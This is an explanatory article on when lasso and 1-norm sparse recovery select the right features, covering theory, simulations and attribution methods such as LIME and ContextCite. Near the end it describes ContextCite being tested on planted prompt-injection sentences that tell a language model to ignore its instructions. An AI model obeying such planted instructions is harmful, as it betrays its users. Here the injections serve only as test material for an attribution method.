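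A guarantee for all sparse vectors still has to cover the one that is hardest to recover. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, studied typical cases. They solved millions of linear programs with random matrices and recorded how often the 1-norm recovered the true vector to six digits. Recovery almost always succeeded for small $k$ and almost always failed for large $k$, with an abrupt change in between. The location of this phase transition depends on two ratios, $n/p$ and $k/n$.

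Geometry explains the abrupt change. The 1-norm ball in $p$ dimensions is a many-sided version of the diamond, and each combination of a support and signs corresponds to one of its faces. Multiplying by $A$ flattens the ball into $n$ dimensions. If a face remains on the surface, the 1-norm recovers all weight vectors with that support and those signs, and if the face ends up in the interior, it recovers none of them. For large random matrices, the share of faces that survive drops from nearly all to nearly none as $k$ crosses a threshold. A parameter $\tau > 0$ traces the curve:

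$$\frac{n}{p} = \frac{2\varphi(\tau)}{\tau + 2[\varphi(\tau) - \tau\Phi(-\tau)]}, \qquad \frac{k}{n} = 1 - \frac{\tau\,\Phi(-\tau)}{\varphi(\tau)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. With half as many rows as features, the transition comes at $k/n \approx 0.385$, or about 38 relevant features for 100 rows and 200 features. For 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it comes at about 560 active features, more than a hundred times as many as the coherence guarantee for the same dictionary. If the search may assume that all weights are non-negative, as the activations of a sparse autoencoder usually are, a higher curve applies and the figure rises to about 670.

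The theory behind the curve assumed matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Donoho and Tanner found the same transition for several other kinds of random matrix, with small deviations that shrank as the problems grew. *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) proved that it also holds for a class of non-Gaussian matrices. *Living on the edge* (2013) listed as an open question whether the threshold for recovering all sparse vectors at once is also sharp. A learned dictionary is not random, so 560 is what a dictionary of this shape could allow, and the limit may be much lower for a real one with many similar directions.

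### The irrepresentable condition

With noise, an explanation should no longer match the target exactly, and the usual method is the lasso. Its penalty creates a difficulty that would exist even if the noise were zero. Suppose the lasso has selected exactly the relevant features $S$, with the correct signs $s$. Because it shrinks their weights, it leaves the residual

$$r = \lambda A_S (A_S^\top A_S)^{-1} s.$$

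By the optimality conditions, an irrelevant feature $j$ stays out of the solution only if $|a_j^\top r| \le \lambda$. Both sides contain a factor of $\lambda$, which cancels, so the condition depends only on the features and the signs of the coefficients. Neither changing $\lambda$ nor collecting more data of the same kind can therefore fix a violation.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named this requirement the irrepresentable condition. In its strong form, there has to be a margin $\eta > 0$ such that, for every irrelevant feature $j$,

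$$|c_j^\top s| \le 1 - \eta, \qquad c_j = (A_S^\top A_S)^{-1} A_S^\top a_j.$$

The vector $c_j$ holds the least-squares weights for predicting feature $j$ from the relevant features. The condition requires that the relevant features not predict any irrelevant feature too well when each prediction weight is multiplied by the sign of the relevant feature's true weight.

The signs matter because the residual consists of what shrinkage has removed from the relevant features. For example, an irrelevant feature might have $c_j = (0.6, 0.6)$. If both true weights are positive, the residual contains a positive remainder of each relevant feature, and the irrelevant feature matches both, so the sum is 1.2 and the condition fails. If one true weight is negative, the two matches cancel, so the sum is 0 and the condition holds. For the condition to hold whatever the signs, the absolute values in $c_j$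 must add up to less than 1.

Zhao and Yu prove that the strong condition is sufficient. With a fixed set of features and a suitable $\lambda$, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the relevant features with the correct signs approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of observations grows. They also prove that a weak form, with $|c_j^\top s| < 1$ and no fixed margin, is necessary, even if we can pick the best $\lambda$ on the lasso path for each data set. The difference between the two forms is a technicality, and the review *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes the condition as sufficient and essentially necessary.

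When the number of features grows along with the data, the condition is still sufficient under extra assumptions. With Gaussian noise, the number of features can even grow as fast as the exponential of a power of the number of observations. Zhao and Yu could not show in a meaningful way that the condition is necessary in this setting.

The 1-norm needs the irrepresentable condition to select the right features, but the count does not. According to Zhao and Yu, searching all subsets with the Bayesian information criterion always finds the right model eventually, where such a search is feasible. The clearest case in which the condition fails is when features are near-duplicates. *Bayesian Recovery for Probabilistic Coalition Structures* (2026) studies features that stand for overlapping groups of agents and are therefore almost identical. With these features, the lasso's probability of selecting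 a wrong one does not shrink to zero at any $\lambda$.

High correlation alone does not violate the condition. If every pair of features has the same positive correlation $r$, the absolute values in $c_j$ add up to $kr/(1 - r + kr)$, which is below 1 for any $r$ below 1. With five relevant features and $r = 0.9$, the sum is 0.978, so the condition holds even though the coherence bound would cover only one feature. The margin is only 0.022, however, so it would take a great deal of data to benefit from the condition. Zhao and Yu also show that the coherence bound, $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, guarantees the condition. No weaker limit on the largest correlation would guarantee it, because they can construct a violation as soon as correlations reach $1/(2k-1)$.

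### How often the condition holds

To test whether the condition predicts success, Zhao and Yu generated 100 sets of 32 features, with five relevant features in each. They ran the lasso 1,000 times on each set, using 100 observations and drawing new noise for each run. They counted a run as a success if any point on the lasso path had the right features and signs. The margin $\eta$ ranged from $-1.02$ to $0.33$ and was negative for 67 of the 100 sets. The lasso succeeded almost every time when $\eta$ was above 0.2 and rarely when $\eta$ was below $-0.3$. The success rate rose most steeply around $\eta = 0$, as the theorems predict.

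To see how common the condition is, they then drew 1,000 random covariance matrices from a Wishart distribution for each number of features $p$ and rescaled them to correlations. Drawing a matrix this way amounts to measuring $p$ independent features on only $p$ observations. All relevant weights were positive. The table gives the percentage of matrices that met the strong condition.

| Share of features that are relevant | 8 features | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
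|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 100 | 93.7 | 83.1 | 68.6 | 43.0 | 19.5 |
| One quarter | 72.7 | 44.9 | 22.3 | 4.3 | under 1 | 0 |
| One half | 33.8 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a quarter of the features are relevant, the condition holds for most of the matrices with 8 features and none of those with 256, even though the typical correlation falls from about 0.35 to about 0.06 as the matrices grow. Many small overlaps with 64 relevant features can still add up to more than 1. If the number of relevant features stays at eight, the condition instead holds more often in larger matrices, rising from 22.3% of those with 32 features to 68.6% of those with 64.

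These percentages depend on the distribution that Zhao and Yu chose. Real features may be more strongly correlated than those in these matrices, or have a structure that favours the lasso. For example, the condition always holds if features lie along a line and their correlation falls by a constant factor with each step. The table still suggests that the condition is much more likely to hold for an explanation with a few relevant features than for one with dozens.

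### How many observations the lasso needs

The theorems above describe what happens as data accumulate. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how much data is enough. For independent Gaussian features, the lasso recovers the support and signs with a probability that approaches 1 in large problems if the number of observations exceeds

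$$2k\log(p-k) + k + 1$$

by any fixed proportion of the first term, and with a probability that approaches 0 if it falls short by such a proportion. For correlated features that satisfy a version of the irrepresentable condition, he proves similar upper and lower limits, but they need not coincide.

The number of candidate features has little effect on the number of observations needed because it enters through a logarithm. Finding 10 relevant features takes about 101 observations when there are 100 candidates and about 195 when there are 10,000. If we treat the 4,096 dimensions of the large dictionary as observations, the threshold allows about 166 active features. Without noise, the typical limit for random directions was about 560. *Price of Quality* (2026) derives sample-size conditions for the lasso when some observations are noisier than others.

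The threshold does not account for the size of the true weights. Wainwright separately assumes that each true weight is large enough that the penalty does not shrink it to zero, which *Explicit Bounds on Hoffman Constants for Sparse Polyhedral Regularizers* (2026) calls a beta-min condition. Without noise, the size of each true weight must exceed the shrinkage, which was 2 for two features with correlation 0.5, opposite signs and $\lambda = 1$.

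When the data are noisy, $\lambda$ can't be made tiny to keep weak features, because irrelevant features correlate with the noise by chance. The largest such correlation grows with the number of candidate features, and $\lambda\eta$ must exceed it to keep all the irrelevant features out. A small margin $\eta$ therefore requires a large $\lambda$, which removes true features with small weights. The lasso can then fail to select the right features on a finite data set even though the irrepresentable condition holds.

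### Which conditions anyone can check

Coherence is easy to compute for a real dictionary, while restricted isometry and the null space property are harder to verify but more informative about the 1-norm. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (2019) notes that coherence and restricted isometry are only sufficient conditions, while the null space property is both necessary and sufficient.

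| Condition | Applies to | A direct check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Null space property | exact data | going through all sets of $k$ features |
| Restricted isometry | exact or noisy data | going through all sets of $2k$ features |
| Coherence bound | exact or noisy data | comparing all pairs of features |
| Irrepresentable condition | noisy data | the true features and their signs |
| Wainwright's threshold | noisy data | the number of relevant features and the distribution of all features |

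The coherence bound can also certify an explanation that has already been found. If the explanation reproduces the target exactly and has fewer than $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$ features, it is the sparsest exact explanation, regardless of the method used to find it. Explanations of real models seldom fit exactly, which limits the use of this certificate.

The irrepresentable condition can hold for the features that the lasso selected even when they are the wrong ones, so checking it on those features proves little. In the lender example, suppose the lasso selects total pay instead of salary and bonus. Total pay alone does not predict salary or bonus perfectly, so the condition holds even though the selection is wrong.

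A more informative test uses the real feature matrix with an artificial target. A researcher chooses a plausible set of features, gives them weights and signs, and computes $c_j^\top s$ for every other feature. Repeating this for many sets shows how often the lasso could recover explanations of that size from these features. The test can't show that the model being explained is linear in the features, which all the theorems assume. The theorems also take the dictionary as given. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), sparse autoencoders had to learn the dictionary and closely matched at most 3.6% of the true features in any run, although earlier theory suggests that sparse coding could recover them in principle.

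## Which features does the 1-norm select when the conditions fail?

When the conditions fail, the 1-norm often selects a feature that overlaps with several relevant ones, because one weight on the overlapping feature adds less to the 1-norm than separate weights on the relevant features. If many features are relevant, irrelevant ones can also be selected, even when all features are independent. When features are nearly identical, the choice among them can be arbitrary. Changing a feature's units can also change which features are selected.

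### A feature that blends two others

The smallest example that Zhao and Yu give has three features. Features 1 and 2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Feature 3 is a blend of them,

$$x_3 = \tfrac23 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac13 e,$$

where $e$ is independent noise with variance 1, so feature 3 also has variance 1. The target is $2x_1 + 3x_2$ plus noise, which makes feature 3 irrelevant. Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 observations and computed the lasso path. Feature 3 entered first and never dropped out.

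With unlimited data, we can work out the path by hand. Let the loss be half the expected squared error. The lasso starts with the feature that has the highest covariance with the target, which is 2 for feature 1, 3 for feature 2 and $\tfrac23(2+3) = \tfrac{10}{3}$ for feature 3. Feature 3 therefore enters when $\lambda$ falls below 10/3. At $\lambda = 7/3$ its weight has grown to 1, and feature 2 matches the residual equally well and joins. While these two are the only selected features, the optimality conditions are

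$$3 - w_2 - \tfrac23 w_3 = \lambda, \qquad \tfrac{10}{3} - \tfrac23 w_2 - w_3 = \lambda,$$

which give $w_2 = (7-3\lambda)/5$ and $w_3 = (12-3\lambda)/5$. Feature 1 joins only at $\lambda = 2/3$, and from there the weights are $2-3\lambda$, $3-3\lambda$ and $3\lambda$. The false feature loses its weight only when $\lambda$ reaches zero.

| $\lambda$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Best set with the same budget |
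|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | feature 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | features 1 and 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 | features 1 and 2 |

With a budget of two features, the lasso selects features 2 and 3, whereas best subset selection selects features 1 and 2. Features 1 and 2 reproduce the target exactly, apart from its noise, while features 2 and 3 leave a mean squared error of 0.8 even with their best weights. With a budget of one, best subset selection also chooses feature 3, the best single predictor, but it drops that feature when the budget rises to two, while the lasso keeps it.

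The lasso keeps feature 3 because doing so lowers the 1-norm. At $\lambda = 1$, the best weights on features 1 and 2 alone are 1 and 2. They have the same error as the lasso solution, but their 1-norm is 3 instead of 2.6. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight of 0.3 on feature 3 supplies 0.2 of feature 1 and 0.2 of feature 2. Together with their own weights, the two relevant features then contribute 1.9 and 2.9, the same as if the lasso could not use feature 3. Using feature 3 only lowers the 1-norm from 4.8 to 4.7. Zhao and Yu describe the mechanism as compensation, in which the penalty shrinks the relevant weights too much and an irrelevant feature that correlates with the relevant ones makes up for part of this shrinkage.

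Refitting by least squares helps in only one of these cases. If the 1-norm selects all three features, refitting gives weights close to 2, 3 and 0, so a reader can see that feature 3 adds nothing. If it selects only features 2 and 3, refitting gives them weights of 1.4 and 2.4, and the reader can't tell from these weights that feature 1 is missing.

Changing the first true weight from 2 to $-2$ removes the error. Feature 3's covariance with the target drops to $\tfrac23(-2+3) = \tfrac23$, so feature 2 enters first and feature 1 follows at $\lambda = 2$. From then on, the residual is $-\lambda x_1 + \lambda x_2$ plus noise, and its covariance with feature 3 is zero. At $\lambda = 1$ the weights are $-1$, 2 and 0. The features and their correlations are the same in both versions, but the irrepresentable condition holds only in this one. An auditor who examines only the feature matrix therefore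 can't tell whether the lasso will select the blend. In the lender example, total pay is a blend of this kind, and it can replace salary and bonus because both raise the score.

### A blend in an exact explanation

The same thing can happen when the explanation has to match the target exactly, so that there is no trade-off between error and penalty. Let $a$, $b$ and $e$ be orthogonal columns of length 1, and add a fourth feature $c = 0.7a + 0.7b + 0.141e$, which also has length 1. The target is $2a + 3b$. An explanation that gives $c$ a weight of $t$ has to adjust the other weights to

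$$2a + 3b = t\,c + (2 - 0.7t)\,a + (3 - 0.7t)\,b - 0.141t\,e.$$

As $t$ rises from zero, each unit adds 1.141 to the 1-norm through $c$ and $e$ and removes 1.4 through $a$ and $b$. The 1-norm therefore keeps falling until the weight of $a$ reaches zero, at $t \approx 2.86$. The solution is then

$$b + 2.86\,c - 0.40\,e,$$

with a 1-norm of 4.26. The true explanation has a 1-norm of 5. Minimising the 1-norm thus replaces one true feature with two false ones and produces a longer explanation than minimising the count, which selects $a$ and $b$.

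If the target is $-2a + 3b$, putting weight on $c$ reduces the magnitude of one of the two true weights and increases the other's by the same amount. This doesn't lower the 1-norm, so minimizing it selects $a$ and $b$.

The error also depends on $e$, even though $e$ is orthogonal to the target. Without $e$, nothing could cancel the small component of $c$ along $e$, so $a$ and $b$ would give the only exact explanation. Adding an irrelevant feature to a dictionary can therefore make the 1-norm select a different irrelevant feature that was already there.

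### False features among independent ones

Both examples rely on a feature that correlates strongly with the relevant ones. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that the lasso also selects irrelevant features without such a feature. The simulation used 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent Gaussian features, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Two hundred features had a true weight of 4, and the rest had a weight of 0. Across 100 runs, the lasso selected about 32 relevant features on average before the first irrelevant one. By the time it had selected all 200 relevant features, about 15% of the selected features were irrelevant. In each run, between 22 and 54 irrelevant features entered before the last relevant one.

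The data contained enough information to avoid these mistakes. Because there were slightly more observations than features, Su and colleagues could fit all the weights by ordinary least squares and rank the features by the size of their weights. The top 200 were then the true ones with probability practically 1.

Independent features still have small correlations in a finite sample, typically about 0.03 here. Each is negligible, but they add up across 200 strong features. Suppose all columns have length 1 and each true weight is $M$. Before the lasso has selected anything, a false feature's match with the target is the sum of 200 small random overlaps, with a standard deviation of about $M\sqrt{200/1010} \approx 0.44M$. A true feature's match is $M$ plus a similar random sum. The largest match among 800 false features is about $1.5M$, and only about 30 of the 200 true features exceed it.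 Stronger effects don't solve the problem, because doubling $M$ doubles every match and leaves the order unchanged.

Su and colleagues explain the errors further along the path by what they call shrinkage noise. Take a target without noise, and suppose the lasso may use only the relevant features and has selected about half of them. Because of the penalty, it leaves a residual of

$$r = \lambda A_S(A_S^\top A_S)^{-1} g,$$

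where $g$ is the sign of the weight for each selected feature and lies between $-1$ and 1 for each of the others. The residual's squared length is proportional to $\lambda^2$ times the number of relevant features. An irrelevant feature is independent of this residual, so it matches it only by chance, with a standard deviation of $\|r\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. If the number of relevant features is a fixed share of $n$, this standard deviation is a fixed fraction of $\lambda$. Every irrelevant feature then has a fixed probability of exceeding $\lambda$, the level at which it can enter, and the expected number that exceed it grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

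The argument is a heuristic, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, but it explains why removing the noise or increasing the true weights does not help. With larger weights, the lasso reaches the halfway point at a larger $\lambda$, so the residual there is larger too. The problem disappears if the number of relevant features is well below $n/\log p$, because the residual is then too short for chance matches to reach $\lambda$.

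### More relevant features, earlier errors

In a later paper, Su (2017), in *When Is the First Spurious Variable Selected by Sequential Regression Procedures?*, derives the rank $T$ at which the first false feature enters. For independent Gaussian features and $k$ equally strong true ones, with $k$ a substantial share of $n$, the result amounts to

$$T \approx m\,p^{-\left(1-\sqrt{m/k}\right)^2}, \qquad m = \frac{n}{2\log p}.$$

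The theorem guarantees this approximation only for the logarithm of $T$. The rank falls as $k$ grows beyond $m$. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and 1,800 features, all the true features entered before any false one as long as there were fewer than about 140 true features. As their number grew beyond that, the first false feature entered earlier. Its rank closely matched the formula, which gives 52 for 320 true features. The formula is less accurate for the experiment with 1,010 observations, where it gives rank 25 and the observed average was about 33.

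Correlated features make the problem much worse. Su took genetic data from 634 people with HIV, with 463 locations in the virus's genome as features, and created an artificial target from $k$ randomly chosen locations with very strong effects. The table shows the average rank of the first false feature over 500 repetitions.

| True features | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
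| Lasso | 10.4 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Forward stepwise | 10.6 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Prediction for independent features | 11.0 | 26.0 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 45.7 | 38.3 | 31.8 |

With 100 true features, the lasso selected fewer than three of them on average before it selected a false one. An explanation of real data can therefore include a false feature among its first few even when the effects are huge and there is almost no noise.

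Forward stepwise selection adds the feature that best matches the residual and then refits all selected weights by least squares, so it does not shrink them. Su proves that the same formula still applies to it when the features are independent, so shrinkage cannot be the whole cause. Early on, most of the residual comes from true features that neither method has selected yet, and their combined effect acts like noise. Both methods choose what to add by comparing one feature at a time with this residual. Best subset selection compares whole sets of features instead, so the effect of one true feature does not count as noise when it evaluates another.

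### The trade-off along the lasso path

Su and colleagues also prove that no choice of $\lambda$ avoids these errors in large problems. Their theorem covers independent Gaussian features when the ratio $\delta = n/p$ and the share $\epsilon$ of relevant features stay fixed as the problem grows. The share of false features among those the lasso selects has a minimum, which is above zero and rises as the lasso finds a larger share of the true features. This minimum applies with or without noise, for true weights of any size, and even if one chooses $\lambda$ after looking at the data.

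If the lasso can find all the true features, the minimum at that point is

$$q = \frac{2(1-\epsilon)\Phi(-t)}{2(1-\epsilon)\Phi(-t) + \epsilon},$$

where $t$ is the largest solution of

$$2(1-\epsilon)\left[(1+t^2)\Phi(-t) - t\varphi(t)\right] + \epsilon(1+t^2) = \delta.$$

Here $t$ is the selection cutoff in multiples of the effective noise, which includes the shrinkage noise, and $2\Phi(-t)$ is the probability that a false feature exceeds the cutoff. The fraction of selected features that are false is $q$. For the experiment above, $\delta = 1.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$ give $t \approx 2.0$ and $q \approx 15\%$, matching the average Su and colleagues observed.

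In some problems, the lasso cannot find all the relevant features. With 300 observations for every 1,000 features, of which 150 are relevant, it finds at most about 68% of the relevant ones at any $\lambda$, however strong their effects are. This limit appears beyond the Donoho–Tanner phase transition, where there are too many relevant features for the 1-norm to recover them even from noiseless data.

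The minimum applies to the most favourable mixture of true weights, with some very large and others close to zero. *The Price of Competition* (2020) finds that, for a given number of relevant features, the lasso selects better when their effects differ more in size, even if this makes some of them weaker, so equally important features are a hard case. *The Complete Lasso Tradeoff Diagram* (2020) extends the analysis from the minimum to the whole region of error rates that the lasso can reach.

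Su and colleagues also prove a contrasting theorem for a penalty on the number of selected features. They keep the same independent features, give all relevant ones the same weight $M$ and assume that there are fewer relevant features than observations. With a penalty suited to $M$, the share of selected features that are false approaches zero and the share of true features found approaches one as first the problem and then $M$ grows large. The theorem gives no fast way to compute the solution, but it shows that the trade-off comes from the 1-norm and not from a lack of information in the data.

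The trade-off also depends on selecting every feature with a nonzero weight. *Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework* (Hidmi and Weinstein, 2026) describes how selecting only the features with the largest lasso weights, at a well-chosen $\lambda$, makes the trade-off much less severe.

### A sparser test

A fifth of all features is a large share for a sparse explanation, so Su and colleagues also tested 18 relevant features among 1,000. They used 250 observations and true weights about nine times the standard deviation of the noise. Over 500 runs, an average of 13.4% of the selected features, or roughly three, were false by the time the lasso had found all 18 relevant ones. Without any noise, the average was 1.7%, and the lasso ranked all true features ahead of the false ones in 75% of runs.

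These results are consistent with the theorems that guarantee success when few features are relevant. For 18 relevant features among 1,000, Wainwright's threshold is about 267 observations, slightly more than the test used. Su and colleagues chose this case because it just satisfies a common simplified version of the threshold, $k < n/(2\log p)$. The test shows that someone who relies on the simplified rule near its limit should expect a few false features. The 1.7% is also nearly the minimum that the trade-off theorem gives for these dimensions, so the theorem can be accurate even when fewer than 2% of the features are relevant.

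### Near-duplicate features

If a dataset contains the same column twice and the best total weight for it is 2, the lasso can assign the two copies weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that every split of the total into nonnegative weights gives the same objective value. A 0-norm penalty rules out using both copies but doesn't favor either one.

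Tibshirani shows how to identify which parts of an explanation are arbitrary in this way. Linear programs can compute the lowest and highest weight that each feature has in any solution at a given $\lambda$. A feature belongs to every solution only if its range excludes zero. For two identical columns, both ranges include zero. Tibshirani also proves that two solutions never give the same feature opposite signs, so the sign of a feature's weight is more reliable than the fact that the weight is nonzero.

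Real features are more often near-duplicates, such as two measurements of the same quantity. The solution is then usually unique, but small random variations in the sample determine which copy it contains. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves this for a target that depends on a hidden quantity and, slightly less strongly, on a directly observed feature. The data contain two equally good noisy copies of the hidden quantity. As the sample grows and the copies become more accurate, the lasso selects one copy and then the directly observed feature, with a probability approaching one half for each copy.

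One way to check the lasso's choices is stability selection, which runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features selected most often. This can mislead when some features are near-duplicates. Each copy appears in about half of the runs and the weaker feature in almost all of them, so a cutoff of, say, 70% removes both copies of the most important quantity. Faletto and Bien simulated ten copies, each correlated at 0.9 with the hidden quantity, alongside ten weaker relevant features and 80 irrelevant ones. Many of the weaker features were selected more often than any of the copies, although any one copy would have been a better predictor.

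An explanation can contain either of two nearly identical columns and predict about equally well, but the choice matters to an auditor who wants to know which column the model uses. Minimising the number of features would not settle that question either, because the wrong column may fit a noisy sample slightly better. The auditor needs data in which the two columns differ.

### Units

Changing a feature's units changes the 1-norm but not the number of nonzero weights, so it can change which features the lasso selects, while best subset selection chooses the same set in any units. In lecture slides, Kempe and Rosenberg (2019) consider two features, one always twice the other, so that all weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 4$ make the same predictions. The 1-norm is 4 if only the smaller feature has a nonzero weight and 2 if only the larger one does, so the lasso selects the larger feature.

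*Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures* (Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2025) gives the exact effect of scale when features are orthogonal. If the loss is the full squared error, a feature with scale $\sigma$ enters when the match between its standardised version and the target exceeds $\lambda/(2\sigma)$. A feature with ten times the scale therefore needs only a tenth of the match, so an irrelevant feature with a large scale can enter while a relevant one with a small scale stays out.

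The usual response is to standardise the features by rescaling each to variance 1. This makes the result independent of the original units, but it does not make the selection correct. All three features in Zhao and Yu's example already have variance 1. If we halve the values of feature 3, its match with the residual from the two relevant features drops from $\tfrac43\lambda$ to $\tfrac23\lambda$, so it never enters and the lasso selects only features 1 and 2. But we can choose this scale only because we already know that feature 3 is irrelevant. Freijeiro-González and colleagues also warn that standardising correlated features one at a time can itself lead to wrong selections.

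Standardising is also only one of several conventions. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, compared it with dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. On four real data sets, the two conventions produced different features. On one of them, triazines, the five features with the largest weights after standardising all had a weight of zero under the other convention.

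Features that are either 0 or 1, such as the presence of a word, have no natural unit of variation. Larsson and Wallin show that how the lasso treats them depends on the share $q$ of ones, through the variance $q(1-q)$. Without scaling, the true weight required for selection is about 25 times as large for a word that appears in 1% of texts as for a word that appears in half of them. Standardising reduces this ratio to about five. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation removes the difference when there is no noise, but it makes the weights of rare features much more sensitive to noise.

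## Does the 1-norm find the input parts that drove a single prediction?

A 1-norm search usually finds the words, patches or sentences behind a prediction if only a few of them matter, their effects add up, and there is enough compute to query the model many times. An explanation method has an advantage over analysis of existing data because it creates its own data by altering the input. The search can still fail when several parts of the input carry the same information. The theorems that guarantee it finds the right features don't apply to masks on deep networks.

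### LIME step by step

LIME builds its small linear model in three steps, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe them:

1. Create altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME picks how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words at random. For an image, it greys out patches of similar pixels.
2. Run the model on each copy and give the copy a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls.
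3. Follow the lasso path on the weighted copies until it has selected K features, then refit their weights by least squares.

Each feature in the explanation records whether a particular word or image patch is present. These features can differ from the ones the model uses. For example, a text classifier may convert words into long lists of numbers that readers can't interpret, but the explanation still refers to words.

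The published software usually skips the lasso. According to its documentation, the Python package lime defaults to forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, for explanations of up to six features. For longer explanations, it fits all the features together and keeps those with the highest weights. It follows the lasso path only if the user asks for it, and it computes the final weights by ridge regression unless the user supplies another method. The R version has the same default, according to R-universe's *Package 'lime'*. Since an explanation of a table row has ten features by default, it normally doesn't use the 1-norm. A study of LIME's errors is therefore evidence about the 1-norm only if the researchers switched the lasso path on.

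### Data that the explainer designs

When an explainer switches each part of the input on or off independently, the switches are uncorrelated except by chance, even for two words that nearly always occur together in real texts. When features are uncorrelated, the 1-norm and the 0-norm select the same ones.

LIME's rule for texts does not quite achieve this. Some copies keep most of the words and others keep few, so a copy that contains one word is more likely to contain another. If the share of words kept is uniform between 0 and 1, a given pair of words appears together in 1/3 of the copies instead of 1/4, and the correlation between their switches is about 1/3 before LIME weights the copies. This does little harm, because every pair has the same correlation. With ten relevant words, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is about 0.83, below the limit of 1, so the condition holds whatever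 the signs of the effects.

For tables, lime can sample each numerical column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation. In the lender example, total pay then varies separately from salary and bonus, which it can't do in the original file. Changing total pay alone doesn't change the model's score, so selecting it in place of the true features wouldn't improve the lasso's fit.

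However, the sample now includes applicants whose total pay is lower than their salary. The training data had no such applicants, so the model's scores for them may reveal little about how it scores real ones. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) cites a related problem with permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time. This method can give highly misleading results because it forces the model to extrapolate.

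### ContextCite and the sentences behind a response

Language models often answer a question from documents supplied in the prompt. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) look for the parts of those documents that caused a particular statement in the answer. Their features are usually sentences. The method removes each sentence with probability 1/2, runs the model on the shortened context and records the probability $p$ of the original statement. After repeating this with different random removals, it fits a lasso to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and uses each sentence's weight as its score. The lasso is fitted to this quantity because, unlike a probability, it can take any value.

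ContextCite does not refit the weights, but shrinkage is small at its usual settings. A switch that is on half the time has a variance of 1/4, so with many ablations the penalty of 0.01 lowers a selected weight by about 0.04. For one news story summary, the four highest scores ranged from 8 to 26. Such a weak penalty can leave small nonzero weights on irrelevant sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly use the scores to rank sentences and take the top few.

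In another example, the context had 98 sentences and 32 ablations were enough for an accurate fit. Ordinary least squares would not have given a unique set of weights with so few ablations. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was nearly equal to the sum of the effects of removing each. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the small number of ablations by a known result that sparse regression requires a number proportional to $k\log d$ when $k$ of the $d$ sentences are relevant.

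Wainwright's threshold gives a rough estimate of how many ablations the lasso needs, although it assumes Gaussian features instead of switches. With three relevant sentences out of 98, the lasso needs about 31 ablations. With three out of 872, the longest context in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' data, it needs only about 45. But with ten out of 98, it needs about 100, which saves nothing over measuring each sentence separately. The method therefore depends on the response relying on few sentences. To check whether responses do, they removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The number was often small, even in long contexts.

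When they used single words as features, the scores predicted the effects of random ablations less well, which they suggest may be because a statement depends on many words or because words interact more strongly than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) nevertheless applies the same lasso procedure to tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes, and relies on sparsity to use fewer ablations than there are sources.

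### Measured accuracy

Testing an explanation's accuracy requires knowing which features the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews and restricted them to at most ten words per review. LIME, with K = 10 and 15,000 altered copies, found more than 90% of the words the models used. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on their output. The 90% is a recall rate, so it does not count irrelevant words that LIME selected when a model used fewer than ten. These models were also far simpler than a modern network.

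Another LIME experiment used a faulty image classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of 27 participants mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 did. This is good evidence that the explanations contained the right patches, at least for a model with one dominant feature.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on language models by planting a cause for it to find. They inserted sentences into the context to take over the response, for example by telling the model to ignore its instructions. ContextCite ranked the planted sentence first in more than 95% of cases. On Llama-3-8B, it did so in 90 of the 91 cases in which one optimised attack had worked. In some of the misses on other attacks, the planted sentence changed only a detail of the response. In one apparent miss, ContextCite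 attributed the model's refusal to summarise an article to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation. The model also refused without the planted text, so the explanation was probably right and the researchers' label wrong.

A planted instruction usually has a much larger effect than anything else in the context, so it is easy to find. For ordinary responses, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity on three data sets and two models. It also matched or beat scoring sentences by removing them one at a time, which takes one run of the model per sentence.

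### Different explanations on different runs

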